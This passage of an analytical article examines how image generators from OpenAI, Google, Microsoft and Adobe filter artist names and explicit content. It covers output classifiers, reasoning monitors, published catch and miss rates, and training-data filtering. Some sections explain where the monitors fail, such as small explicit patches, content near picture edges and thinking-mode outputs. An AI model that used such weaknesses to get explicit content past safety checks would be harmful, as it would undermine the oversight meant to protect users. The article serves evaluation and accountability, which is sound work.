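The explanation about training data could still be correct. Firefly may have both a filter and a model that learned little about Picasso's paintings. Users can't test this by typing his name, because the filter removes it before the prompt reaches the model. Only the Miró result here is evidence about what the model had learned, and it comes from a single prompt.

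It is also unclear how Adobe chose the names. All four painters are dead, so this was not a rule about living artists. Copyright does not explain the choice either. Van Gogh's paintings are long out of copyright, and Miró's name was accepted even though he died ten years after Picasso. Trademarks are a more likely explanation, given Stohlmeyer's reply and Adobe's concern about brands, but Adobe's help page does not confirm this.

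Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters*, updated in June 2026, bars people who sell pictures through Adobe Stock from using an artist's name in the prompt, title or keywords of AI-generated content. It also bars references such as "in the style of". The policy does not describe what Firefly does when a user types an artist's name.

### Microsoft's opt-out and Google's list

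In the June 2026 version of its *Frequently asked questions* for Bing Image Creator, its free image generator, Microsoft leaves it to living artists, celebrities and organisations to use a form for reporting concerns to request limits on images "associated with their names and brands". Microsoft's *Copilot in PowerPoint image suggestions FAQ*, last reviewed that month, contains the same offer. An August 2026 copy of the *Frequently asked questions* lacks the offer and the surrounding material on responsible AI, so it is uncertain whether the offer still appears there.

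Microsoft has broadened the offer. PC Gamer's *Bing's AI image generator allows artists to 'limit' its access* quoted an earlier version that covered only living artists, who could report their names to Microsoft "for limiting the creation of images". The magazine complained in its headline that artists could not block the imitation outright. That complaint still applies. Microsoft does not explain in its help pages what "limit" means, whether it accepts every request, or whether the limit covers images that resemble an artist's work when the prompt does not name the artist.

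OpenAI says DALL·E 3 declines requests for living artists' styles, but it may not do so in Bing's Image Creator, since safeguards can differ between products that use the same model. In 2026 Image Creator let users choose between DALL·E 3, GPT-4o and one of Microsoft's own models. Microsoft's help page does not mention an automatic refusal for living artists, even for the two OpenAI models.

Google Cloud, Google's service for business customers, lists what its image tools must not generate, and the list doesn't include artists' styles. Android Authority's *Good luck using Nano Banana to fake your Disney vacation* also reported Google's block on Disney prompts, but that block was for characters.

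## Checking the finished picture for explicit content

A blocklist of words does little against nudity, because people can describe a naked body in many ways without using an obviously sexual term. Testers of early versions of DALL·E 3 found that harmless words could also lead to forbidden pictures. OpenAI saw this as a weakness of prompt checks and a reason to use several layers of protection, including an output classifier that examined each finished picture, whatever the user had typed.

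OpenAI still needed the classifier after filtering the most explicit pictures out of the training data, because it found that the early model "maintained the ability to generate racy content", meaning nudity or sexual content.

### How DALL·E 3's classifier worked

OpenAI built the classifier from two networks, and a picture went through them in three steps:

1. CLIP, an existing network that had learned to match pictures with text, turned the picture into a list of numbers summarising what was in it. OpenAI kept CLIP "frozen", which means that it did not change CLIP's weights while training the classifier.
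2. A small second model turned those numbers into a single score for how racy the picture was.
3. The system compared the score with a threshold and treated the picture as racy if the score was higher.

The threshold involves a trade-off. If a developer lowers it, the classifier catches more explicit pictures but also flags more harmless ones. Two rates describe the result:

*true positive rate = explicit pictures flagged / all explicit pictures*

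*false positive rate = harmless pictures flagged / all harmless pictures*

To label pictures for training the small model, OpenAI first used a text filter to sort users' prompts into safe and unsafe, and gave each picture the label of its prompt. Many of these labels were wrong, because an unsafe prompt can produce a harmless picture. To correct them, OpenAI ran the pictures through a Microsoft service that scores how likely a picture is to be racy. OpenAI found the service's yes-or-no result unreliable, so it checked 1,024 pictures by hand and chose its own cut-off score. With the corrected labels, the false positive rate on one test set fell from 16.9% to 9.6%, and the true positive rate hardly changed.

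Pictures with only a small explicit area were harder to detect. OpenAI made artificial training examples by covering a fifth of each harmless picture with a racy one. A classifier trained on these alone might have learned to flag any picture with a patch pasted into it. OpenAI therefore made matching copies in which the patch was another harmless picture, so that only the content of the patch differed.

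OpenAI tested the result on 64 difficult pictures, many with small offending areas. The counts below come from the percentages it published.

| Version of the classifier | Pictures caught, out of 64 |
|---|---|
| First version | 1 (1.6%) |
| After better settings, corrected labels and more data | 31 (48.4%) |
| After training on pasted patches as well | 41 (64.1%) |
| The same, scoring three crops of each picture | 50 (78.1%) |

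The last improvement required no new training. The classifier had been looking at a square from the centre of each picture, so it could miss something near the edge of a wide or tall one. OpenAI had it score three overlapping or adjacent squares and keep the highest score:

*score = max(first crop, centre crop, last crop)*

Even then, 14 of the 64 pictures got past it. OpenAI had picked this set for its difficulty, and the same version caught 93.9% of the racy pictures in a set from the early trial. It wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless pictures in another set. Users might not have noticed such a mistake, because the system could respond to a flag by steering a second attempt away from racy content.

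### A monitor that works from a policy

By March 2025, OpenAI had added a "safety-focused reasoning monitor" to its checks on finished pictures. In the card for GPT-4o's image generation, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it blocked finished pictures with this monitor and other controls, including classifiers for child sexual abuse material. In Images 2.0, released in April 2026, OpenAI used the monitor on prompts and uploaded pictures as well.

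DALL·E 3's classifier learned a single category from labelled examples. A monitor that reasons about policy can in principle take more into account, such as whether a naked body appears in a medical diagram or a sexual scene. OpenAI calls its internal version Safety Reasoner in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, a post about related models it released for others to use. Safety Reasoner evaluates generated pictures step by step and blocks unsafe ones in real time. OpenAI adjusts its policies as it learns more about the risks in practice, so what the monitor blocks can change while the image model stays the same.

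This kind of check takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI says that safety reasoning used up to 16% of the total in some launches. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes two ways the company saves time. Smaller, faster classifiers choose which content Safety Reasoner will assess, and in some cases Safety Reasoner runs in the background so the user doesn't have to wait. However, the smaller classifiers may fail to pass something on, and a background check may come too late to stop the user from seeing it. The report does not tie either method to pictures, and for Images 2.0 OpenAI says that the monitor checks each picture before the user sees it.

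The technical report also warns that a dedicated classifier may perform better on more complex risks. A reasoning monitor is therefore not necessarily more accurate than the older classifiers, and its catch rate has to be measured.

### What Images 2.0 made before the checks

OpenAI published a test of its checks for Images 2.0. It wrote prompts designed to draw out forbidden pictures in all the categories it tracks, including violence and sexual content. An automatic grader judged the resulting pictures, and OpenAI used the consensus of ten judgements to decide whether each picture broke its content policy. It then worked out which of its checks would have caught each picture that did.

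OpenAI ran the test in the standard mode and in a "thinking" mode, which uses reasoning and tools such as web search to prepare the picture.

| Result | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violative pictures | 685 (22.0% of all pictures) | 464 (6.7% of all pictures) |
| Caught by the picture check | 598 (87.3% of violative pictures) | 357 (76.9%) |
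| Caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by at least one check | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both checks | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| "Safe output" | 3,085 (99.1% of all pictures) | 6,886 (99.2% of all pictures) |

The two checks overlap a lot. In standard mode, the number of violative pictures that both would have caught is

*598 + 529 − 658 = 469*

Only the picture check would have caught another 129 violative pictures, and only the prompt check another 60. The number reaching the user would have been 156 with only the prompt check, 87 with only the picture check, and 27 with both.

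The same 27 pictures are behind both "99.1% safe" and "3.9% missed". The two figures divide by different totals:

*27 / 3,112 = 0.9% of all pictures, which leaves 99.1%*

*27 / 685 = 3.9% of the violative pictures*

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The first shows how often these prompts would have produced a forbidden picture in the product, and the second shows how good the checks are. The first is a poor measure of the checks because 2,427 of the 3,085 "safe" outputs were pictures that did not break the policy anyway. With no checks at all, the model would have scored 78.0%. A developer could also raise the first figure without changing the second by adding prompts that never lead to a picture that breaks the policy.

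The model made all 685 violative pictures in the table, so whatever OpenAI had done to the training data, it had not removed the model's ability to make them.

The evidence is less direct for sexual pictures, because the table combines every category and OpenAI does not say how many of the 685 were sexual. OpenAI also warns in the same card that the model's realism could, "absent safeguards", allow more convincing deepfakes, including sexual ones, which suggests that the model can draw them.

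The catch rates also depend on the grader. If the grader and the monitor both miss a violative picture, it isn't counted among the 685, and the 3.9% is too low. The grader could also be too strict, which would make the model look worse than it is.

OpenAI does not report how many of the 2,427 acceptable pictures its checks would have blocked. The "safe output" figure counts a blocked violative picture as a success and has no penalty for blocking an acceptable one, so a system that blocked everything would score 100%. OpenAI had published false positive rates for DALL·E 3's classifier, so readers could see how often it flagged acceptable pictures as well as what it caught.

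These percentages don't apply to the 4 billion pictures that people make with OpenAI's tools each week, since most users are not trying to break the rules. Still, if one picture in a million broke the rules and got past the checks, that would be 4,000 pictures a week.

### Why thinking mode misses a larger share

In thinking mode, Images 2.0 made far fewer pictures that violated OpenAI's policies. OpenAI attributes this to training the thinking model to turn adversarial requests into safe ones. The first run of 3,112 prompts produced so few violations that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to collect enough, which is why the total is 6,944.

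In thinking mode, the checks missed 12.5% of the pictures that broke the rules, about three times the share in standard mode. OpenAI does not explain the difference, but the thinking model had probably already turned the obvious requests into something harmless, so the remaining violations were harder to recognise. As a share of all pictures, the misses were almost the same in the two modes, at 0.8% and 0.9%.

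The modes had similar "safe output" figures, but standard mode depended much more on the checks, while thinking mode depended more on the model that prepares the request. That model changes what the system attempts. This doesn't establish that the system has lost the ability to make explicit pictures, and the system made 464 of them in this test.

At one point, OpenAI describes the 22.0% and 6.7% as "blocking at the generation layer". By its own definitions, these are the shares of pictures that broke the policy, measured before any check had blocked anything.

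### Sexual content in the Images 2.5 test

In September 2026, OpenAI published results by category for Images 2.5, which comes in two versions called Sunburst and Flare. It ran Images 2.0 on the same prompts for comparison. For sexual content, the results were:

| Model | Safe picture | Blocked | Violative picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% |
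| Images 2.0 | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |

The system nearly always relied on a block for sexual prompts, but in every other category of the test, at least 72.9% of the prompts given to Sunburst led to a safe picture.

OpenAI no longer reports how many violative pictures the model made before the checks. It defines the "blocked" column as cases in which its moderation stopped the prompt and the user saw no picture, which could include both refused prompts and withheld pictures. The published row therefore doesn't show how often the model made sexual pictures. It might have made hardly any, if the prompt check stopped nearly all of these requests, or it might have made them in about 90% of cases, if the system withheld a violative picture each time.

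There is slight evidence for the second possibility. OpenAI labels the column "Unsafe Generation Blocked", which suggests that there was a picture to block. Across all categories, the blocked and shown cases for Images 2.0 add up to 24.7%, not far from the 22.0% of pictures that the April test found violative. But the two tests may have used different prompts, and the similarity could be a coincidence. The April card gave the share of violative pictures directly. The newer card doesn't, so it is less useful for judging the model, even though it has more detail on categories.

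The difference between 0.52% and 2.07% looks like a large improvement. OpenAI does not publish the number of sexual prompts, but the percentages allow a reconstruction. The smallest number that fits all nine of them is 193:

*Sunburst: 20 safe + 172 blocked + 1 shown = 193*

*Flare: 28 safe + 163 blocked + 2 shown = 193*

*Images 2.0: 20 safe + 169 blocked + 4 shown = 193*

On this reading, Sunburst let through one violative picture and Images 2.0 let through four. With so few cases, the true rates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval, a range of rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 0.01% to 2.9% for Sunburst and from about 0.6% to 5.2% for Images 2.0. A total that is a multiple of 193 pictures would also fit the percentages, so the real counts could be higher and the intervals narrower.

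OpenAI itself found no significant difference in the share of violative pictures shown, for sexual content or any other category. It used McNemar's test, which looks only at the prompts on which two systems gave different results. If the reconstruction is right, the test had no chance of finding an improvement here. Even if Sunburst had let nothing through, four prompts with different results would have given a *p*-value of

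*2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125*

which is well above OpenAI's cut-off of 0.05. Anyone who claims that Images 2.5 leaks a quarter as many sexual pictures as its predecessor is relying on about three pictures.

Comparing results between cards is also risky. In April, 0.87% of the test pictures from Images 2.0 in standard mode violated policy and got past the checks. In September, OpenAI reported 1.64% for what it called the Images 2.0 baseline. It doesn't explain the change, which could come from new prompts, different grading or different safeguards. OpenAI cautions that its automatic labels may contain errors and that the findings apply to one fixed set of prompts and one configuration.

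These figures are for an older product. OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November 2026 and lists a separate system card for it on its *Deployment safety* page.

OpenAI has been more open about a narrower classifier, which detects child sexual abuse material. On 16 November, it published a model card for the classifier (OpenAI, 2026), with sections on its architecture and training data, its performance across demographic groups, and its precision in real use (the share of flagged pictures that belong in the category). In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) called the release "a rare move" in a field where platforms have depended on a few opaque classifiers. The Images 2.0 and 2.5 cards don't give precision in real use for adult sexual content.

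### Google's filter codes and adjustable settings

Google publishes less about how well its checks work, but it gives software developers more information about individual blocks. In its documentation for Gemini's image generation on Vertex AI, its cloud platform for building AI products, Google Cloud distinguishes three outcomes:

- The model refuses, usually with a text reply that it can't generate unsafe images.
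- A filter blocks the prompt, and the API returns a reason along with feedback on the prompt.
- A filter blocks the response, and the API returns a code such as IMAGE_SAFETY.

Google also lists numerical codes for categories of blocked content. Sexual content has one code for prompts and two for finished pictures. A developer who receives one of the picture codes learns that the model made a picture and that a filter classed it as sexual, though the filter might be wrong. Users of most image generators cannot find this out.

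Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*, which covers another family of Google image models, gives an example in which a developer asks for four pictures and gets two, along with a message that the current threshold "filtered out 2 generated images" and that Google will not charge for them. The message appears only if the developer has turned on explanations. Otherwise the API returns just the two pictures, and the developer has to notice that the others are missing.

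Customers can also adjust how strictly Imagen filters sensitive pictures. If a customer relaxes the setting and then receives a kind of picture that the API used to withhold, the filter was blocking it, since the model is the same at both settings. In *Configure Responsible AI safety settings*, Google Cloud describes the setting as the customer's choice but elsewhere tells customers to contact their account team if they want to be able to change a threshold, so it is not entirely clear who may do this. According to the same page, the available settings also vary between versions of Imagen.

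Developers can request the scores behind some of Imagen's filtering decisions. In Google's example, a picture that passed the filters has a score of 0.1 for "Porn" and 0.2 for "Violence". Google rounds the scores to one decimal place and leaves out those of some sensitive filters. It returns no scores for blocked pictures, so developers can't see how far a blocked picture was over the threshold.

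Google enforces certain filters "regardless of user settings", according to a reply in the thread *Gemini-2.5-flash returning finishReason* on its developer forum. The writer probably works for Google, since they refer to "our content moderation pipeline", but they were answering a question about personal data in an uploaded picture, not nudity.

Other forum posts complain that the filters blocked harmless pictures. In *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, a user in the lingerie and sleepwear industry reported that the product had been useful for months and then began to reject pictures of models in lingerie. Text prompts that mentioned swimwear or a nightgown failed too. Another user, who was building a virtual try-on tool for clothes, found that office wear and hiking clothes worked but sleepwear and beachwear often did not.

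In *Vertex API image safety might be bugged*, a user described a magazine cover that the Gemini app and two other Google tools accepted. The Vertex API blocked the same picture as an IMAGE_SAFETY violation in all of a few dozen attempts, whatever safety settings the user chose.

These few complaints are consistent with a filter that makes mistakes, differs between Google's products and changes without notice, but other people can't check the pictures. An update to the model could also explain the sudden rejections of sleepwear, and the posts don't show how common such problems are.

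Google's model cards give no rate for blocked or missed pictures. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), which covers the model behind Nano Banana Pro, lists "dataset filtering", several training methods and "product-level mitigations such as safety filtering". It describes automated tests, attempts by specialist teams to find weaknesses, and assessments by people outside the development team, but gives no results from any of them for sexual content. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) lists the same measures.

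Both cards give many figures on quality. For example, Google DeepMind rates Gemini 3 Pro Image at 1098 ± 11 for stylisation, against 933 ± 7 for an earlier Google model, based on which pictures people preferred. For more on content safety, the cards refer readers to the model cards for the underlying Gemini models. A block rate for pictures would depend on the image product, though, and each card's introduction lists "safety performance" among the things a model card should provide.

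### Microsoft's tests without published results

Microsoft is unusually direct in its *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (September 2026), writing that image generators "are assumed to be able to produce harmful or unexpected content". It lists sexual content and nudity among the common risks. Microsoft filters the training data and adds classifiers to the system, but it still makes this assumption, and it aims to reduce harmful pictures without promising to eliminate them. The statement is about image generators in general and isn't a measurement of MAI-Image-2.6, but after reading it, it is hard to take Microsoft's filters as a claim that the model can no longer produce such content.

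Microsoft's system checks both prompts and finished pictures to "help detect and block" content that breaks the rules. Microsoft does not describe how the picture check works or mention a setting customers could adjust.

Microsoft's results are difficult to interpret because each model card depends on an earlier one. For MAI-Image-2.6, Microsoft reports that safety performance was "broadly consistent with the prior model version", which was MAI-Image-2.5. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.5 Model Card* (2026), from June, describes several rounds of testing by a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. The team tested the model before and after Microsoft added safeguards, passed its findings to the developers, and then tested again. The card does not give the attacks' success rate before or after the safeguards were added.

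Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2 Model Card* (2026), the March card for the version before that, gives slightly more detail. It describes a similar process covering eight categories of harm, after which the number of findings "decreased significantly". The remaining problems generally took moderate to high effort to reproduce. Microsoft doesn't report the number of findings before or after, so the size of the decrease is unknown, and it gives no separate result for sexual content.

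Microsoft's Azure catalogue gives even less information about the same model, *MAI Image 2*, whose provider is Microsoft's own AI division. Under "Safety evaluations", the entry reads "The provider has not supplied this information".

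## Filtering sexual images out of the training data

Developers can also remove explicit pictures from the training data to try to keep a model from learning to draw them. In 2022 OpenAI described in detail how it had done this for DALL·E 2, the predecessor of DALL·E 3. It wrote that without the filter, the model would learn to make explicit images when users asked for them, and might even return them for harmless prompts.

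### How OpenAI built the DALL·E 2 filter

DALL·E 2 learned from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the internet, far more than people could look through. OpenAI therefore trained classifiers to find sexual content and graphic violence, using an approach it had already tried on GLIDE, an earlier image generator of its own:

1. Write a specification of what belongs in each category.
2. Collect a few hundred examples, including pictures that belong in the category and pictures that don't.
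3. Improve the classifier by active learning, which means choosing the pictures that people label next according to where the classifier tends to go wrong.
4. Run the finished classifier on the whole dataset and remove whatever it flags.

OpenAI used active learning to reduce two kinds of classifier mistake. To reduce false alarms, it set the classifier to flag nearly every explicit picture and had people label what was flagged. Most of the flagged pictures were harmless, so they gave the classifier many examples of what not to flag.

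To find explicit pictures that the classifier missed, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of it on different parts of the labelled data and noted which explicit pictures they tended to misclassify. It then searched the unlabelled data for similar-looking pictures and had people label them. Because the search started from known mistakes, it could still have missed explicit pictures unlike anything in the labelled set.

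OpenAI chose a filter threshold that favoured recall (the share of explicit or graphic pictures that were removed) over precision (the share of removed pictures that were explicit or graphic). It reasoned that it could teach the model more later, whereas "it's much harder to make the model forget" something.

The sexual and violence filters together removed about 5% of the dataset. Most of the removed pictures did not break OpenAI's content policy. OpenAI does not say what share of the violating pictures the filters caught, only that it tuned the filters for "a low miss-rate".

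In a dataset of this size, even a low miss rate leaves a lot of pictures behind. Suppose that 2 million of every 100 million pictures were explicit or graphic, and that the filter missed 1% of them:

*2,000,000 × 0.01 = 20,000*

The model would then still learn from 20,000 such pictures for every 100 million in the original data. These numbers are only an illustration, and outsiders can't calculate the real ones without knowing the recall. They also can't tell how many explicit pictures a model must be trained on before it can generate one.

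### The GLIDE comparison

To check that the filters worked, OpenAI trained two GLIDE models with the same settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. A clear difference between the two models' pictures would therefore almost certainly come from the filter. Nobody outside the company could run this test on a closed generator.

OpenAI says the filtered model "generally produced less explicit or graphic content" when prompted for such content. That claim combines sexual and violent pictures. OpenAI does not report how often either model produced them, how many prompts it used or who judged the pictures. The claim would be true whether the share of explicit pictures fell from 90% to 80% or from 90% to 1%. OpenAI also does not report repeating the comparison with DALL·E 2 itself.

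OpenAI published much better figures for another change to the same data. The models it built before DALL·E 2 sometimes reproduced training pictures. OpenAI generated pictures for 50,000 prompts from the training data and found a few hundred copies. All the copied pictures had many near-duplicates in the dataset, so OpenAI removed near-duplicates, which shrank the dataset by almost a quarter. It then trained a new model on the remaining data, repeated the search and found no copies.

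That result is much easier to assess, because OpenAI gives the number of prompts and the outcome before and after removing repeated images. But it doesn't suggest that filtering would work equally well against nudity. Repetition led the models to copy pictures, so removing the repeats dealt with the cause. A model can learn what a human body looks like from millions of different pictures, and a filter for sexual content isn't meant to remove most of them.

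### How the filter reduced pictures of women

Filtering also had a side effect in the GLIDE comparison. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew almost only men. OpenAI suggested that the filter might have removed more pictures of women, either because the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men or because the classifiers were themselves biased.

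OpenAI checked the filter's effect by counting words in the captions. After filtering, "woman" appeared 14% less often and "man" 6% less often. The classifiers used only the images, so the wording of the captions did not affect which images were removed.

OpenAI corrected for the imbalance by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. It illustrated the idea with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, two thirds of the remaining pictures show cats, and counting each remaining dog picture twice restores the balance.

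For the real data, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, after drawing equally from both. The weight of a picture was

*weight = P(unfiltered | picture) / P(filtered | picture)*

If the classifier gave a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, the picture's weight was 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. In the example with cats and dogs, the formula gives each dog a weight of 1.5 and each cat a weight of 0.75, so a dog counts twice as much as a cat. Weighting the training pictures this way shrank the changes in the frequency of "woman" and "man" to about 1%.

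The correction may have partly worked against the filter. It gives the most weight to the kinds of picture that the filter removed at the highest rate, and for a sexual-content filter these could include suggestive pictures that were not explicit enough to remove. OpenAI may have limited this effect by keeping the second classifier simple, so that it would pick up broad categories and not copy the filter's exact rule. OpenAI does not report whether the reweighted model made more explicit pictures than the filtered one.

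### The looser filter for DALL·E 3

In 2023, OpenAI said it had "made an effort to filter the most explicit content" from DALL·E 3's training data, including graphic sexual and violent content and some hate symbols. It said it extended the DALL·E 2 method but loosened the broad filters for sexual and violent images, and added more specific filters for important subcategories such as graphic sexualisation.

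OpenAI says that it "lowered the threshold" on the broad filters. It must have meant that the filters removed fewer pictures, since it adds that the change enlarged the training dataset. A lower threshold would normally remove more.

The change also reduced the bias against pictures of women. The DALL·E 2 filters had removed many harmless pictures, and the looser DALL·E 3 filters would have kept more of these. They probably also let in some mildly sexual pictures that the older filters would have caught. OpenAI was no longer trying to remove everything sexual even if that meant losing a great many harmless pictures.

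The early version of DALL·E 3 still made racy pictures, most noticeably of women, and occasionally did so even for innocent prompts, such as one about someone enjoying a picnic in a park. These examples were only suggestive or borderline, but OpenAI had said that it filtered DALL·E 2's data partly to prevent unrequested explicit pictures.

By launch, OpenAI had reduced racy results to 0.7% on a set of prompts designed to cause them. It reports this figure where it describes steering a second attempt away from racy content, but doesn't give the earlier rate or estimate how much the data filter contributed. It also doesn't say whether it trained the early and launch versions on exactly the same filtered data, so the early version's abilities may not reflect the final filter.

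### What OpenAI says about Images 2.5

By September 2026 the description had become much shorter. In the card for Images 2.5, OpenAI says it uses safety classifiers "to help prevent or reduce the use of harmful or sensitive content" in training. This would be true even if many harmful or sensitive images remained in the training data.

The only explicit material OpenAI names in this passage is "sexual content involving a minor". The broader phrase "harmful or sensitive content" could include adult nudity, but OpenAI does not say so, and it gives neither a filtering threshold nor the share of data removed. The card's tests measure the whole system, so their results don't show the effect of the data filter alone.

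OpenAI also trained Images 2.5 partly on material that its users, trainers and researchers provided or generated. A filter that covered only pictures from the internet would miss anything explicit in that material. OpenAI describes its filtering as part of a general data processing pipeline, which suggests that the filtering covers all sources, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the safety classifiers do.

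### Google's statement is in a card for a text model

Google DeepMind does not describe the filtering in the cards for its recent image models. Each card refers readers to the card for the Gemini model the image generator is built on, and some of those refer them to another card. For example, the data processing section of the card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image points to the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, which points to Gemini 3 Pro for its training data. *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* also leads to Gemini 3 Pro, through the *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card*.

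| Image model | First card that Google refers to | Next card |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | Gemini 3 Pro | |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Pro |

All three routes lead to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), where Google says it filters irrelevant or harmful content from its data "on a case-by-case basis", including pornographic content, violent content and content that violates laws on child sexual abuse material. "Case-by-case" could mean that Google filters only some datasets or that it judges each item separately. Google does not explain which, or describe the classifier, the threshold or the share of data it removed.

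Gemini 3 Pro accepts images but produces only text. Google DeepMind publishes some safety results in the Gemini 3 Pro card, comparing the model with its predecessor, but they cover its written answers to text and images. Following every reference from an image model's card therefore leads to no test of whether the filtering made explicit images less common.

Google makes a weaker claim still in the public summary of training content that EU law requires. *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, including Gemini 3 Pro Image and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, says that data processing "may involve" filtering out pornographic content. Read literally, this does not commit Google to having filtered any. Google probably did filter some, since the model card's wording is firmer, but no one could use either document to show that it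 filtered too little.

Google's other cards vary in how specific they are. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash*, from the previous generation, mentions "safety filtering" in its passage on data processing, but not pornography. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card*, from May 2025, describes the filtering for that image model without referring readers elsewhere. It lists the "removal of unsafe, violent, or low-quality images" but does not define "unsafe".

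These documents do not cover Google's newest image generator, Nano Banana 2.1. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index lists a card for it, which Google updated on 6 October 2026.

### Microsoft removes "sensitive data" without defining it

Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2.6 / 2.6-Flash* (2026) gives more detail about where the pictures came from. Microsoft used more than a billion, including some from Wikipedia, some acquired under confidential agreements, and some that its Bing crawler collected from the web. At the illustrative rates used above for DALL·E 2, a filter would leave 200,000 explicit or graphic pictures in a billion.

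Under the heading "Sensitive content removal", Microsoft says it filters out sensitive data with "Microsoft-approved image understanding and safety classifiers", applies Bing's safety filters to the crawled pictures, and excludes content that violates its Responsible AI policies. It does not define "sensitive", so readers can't tell whether the classifiers remove all nude images, only pornography, or also non-sexual material such as private documents.

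Microsoft writes in the summary that the crawled pictures came disproportionately from a handful of large social platforms and image hosts, and that it filtered them "as described in Section 3.2". That section is one sentence, in which Microsoft says it follows applicable laws and best practices to avoid or remove illegal content. Adult nudity is legal in most places, so the sentence doesn't establish that Microsoft removed it.

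Microsoft also had AI models write new captions for many of the pictures, partly "to avoid sensitive content". Microsoft does not explain how the new captions do this. If they only leave out sexual details, the model would have less chance to connect sexual words with what the pictures show, but it would still learn from the pictures.

Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2.5* (2026), from a few months earlier, describes the filtering in the same words. The two models may have had the same filter, or Microsoft may have changed it without changing the description. Neither summary contains an error rate or compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one.

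### Adobe adds human moderators

Adobe trains Firefly largely on licensed and openly licensed pictures, but it still needs a filter because these can contain sexual content. In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which covers Firefly Image Model 5, Adobe says its policy is to scan all visual training content with classifiers that identify and remove child sexual abuse material. It says it also uses classifiers and human moderators in a process "designed to ensure" that the training content meets its policies on harmful content.

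The second measure depends on what those policies prohibit, since a company's rules may not count every sexual or nude picture as harmful. Adobe links to the policies but doesn't explain in the summary how it treats ordinary nudes, such as life drawings or classical sculptures.

Human moderators may well catch images that a classifier misses, but they can only have checked a small part of the data. Adobe trained the model on more than a billion images, and one person viewing an image every second, day and night, would need almost 32 years to view a billion. Adobe does not say how it chooses the images that moderators check, how often moderators disagree with the classifiers, or how many forbidden images get past both.

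Midjourney doesn't mention filtering sexual images out of its training data in its community guidelines or in its answer to Disney and Universal's lawsuit. The studios' experts may learn whether it filtered them when they examine the data, but they are looking for the studios' films and have little reason to check for sexual images.

The table compares the filtering statements of the other four companies.

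| Model | What the developer says it filters | How | Error rate or test of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | Sexual content and graphic violence | Classifiers with a strict threshold | No error rate, but most of the removed 5% was harmless. GLIDE comparison without figures. |
| DALL·E 3 | "The most explicit content" | Looser broad filters, plus narrower ones | None given |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 | "Harmful or sensitive content" | Safety classifiers | None given |
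| Gemini 3 Pro family | Pornographic, violent and illegal content, "case-by-case" | Not stated | None given |
| MAI-Image-2.6 | "Sensitive data" | Safety classifiers and Bing's filters | None given |
| Firefly Image Model 5 | Child sexual abuse material and content that breaks Adobe's policies | Classifiers and human moderators | None given |

### What a filtered model may still be able to draw

Even a filter that caught every explicit picture might not stop a model from making one, because the problem with Spiderman applies here too. Nudity may be even harder to filter out, since a model can learn about bodies, skin and poses from medical drawings and from pictures of athletes, marble statues and people in swimwear. A developer can't remove all of these without making the model worse at drawing people in general. For MAI-Image-2.6, Microsoft instead paid "special attention" to portraits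 and full-body shots so that the model would draw people accurately.

Filtering probably works better against graphic sexual acts than against plain nudity. The details of a sexual act appear mainly in the pictures that a filter removes, so the model has fewer examples to learn from. To generate a nude, it may only have to combine body shapes with bare skin, both of which are common in the remaining pictures.

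The DALL·E 3 result doesn't prove that the early model had combined what it learned in this way. It could have learned to make racy pictures from explicit ones that the filter missed, or from mildly sexual ones that OpenAI kept on purpose when it loosened the broad filters. Since "racy" covers plain nudity, the model may never have been able to draw the most graphic things that the filter targeted.

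To separate these explanations, someone would have to train models that differ only in how their training data was filtered, then count the explicit pictures each one makes. Counting is easy with open-weight models, but comparing two that a developer has already released doesn't isolate the effect of filtering if they also differ in size, captions or training method. The GLIDE comparison avoided that problem, and it would have been strong evidence of what filtering achieves if the counts had been published.

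The effect of a filter also depends on any later training. OpenAI chose a strict threshold because it could add knowledge later by training the model further, but the model can also learn from explicit pictures if they get into that later training. The company controls this with a closed generator, since users don't have the weights and can't retrain them, whereas anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it on explicit pictures.

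Filtering the training data does not screen the pictures that users upload to a closed generator. Images 2.5 lets users upload a picture for editing, and OpenAI's check on uploads may miss nudity in it. The model can then copy or alter the naked body in that picture instead of generating one from what it learned in training.

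## Licensed training data and artists' styles at Adobe

Adobe's best-known claim about Firefly concerns where its training data comes from, rather than what is filtered out of it. Adobe says it trains Firefly on licensed content, such as pictures from Adobe Stock, and on public-domain content whose copyright has expired. It pays Adobe Stock contributors for this use. It also says that it has never trained Firefly on users' content and does not "mine the web or video hosting sites for content".

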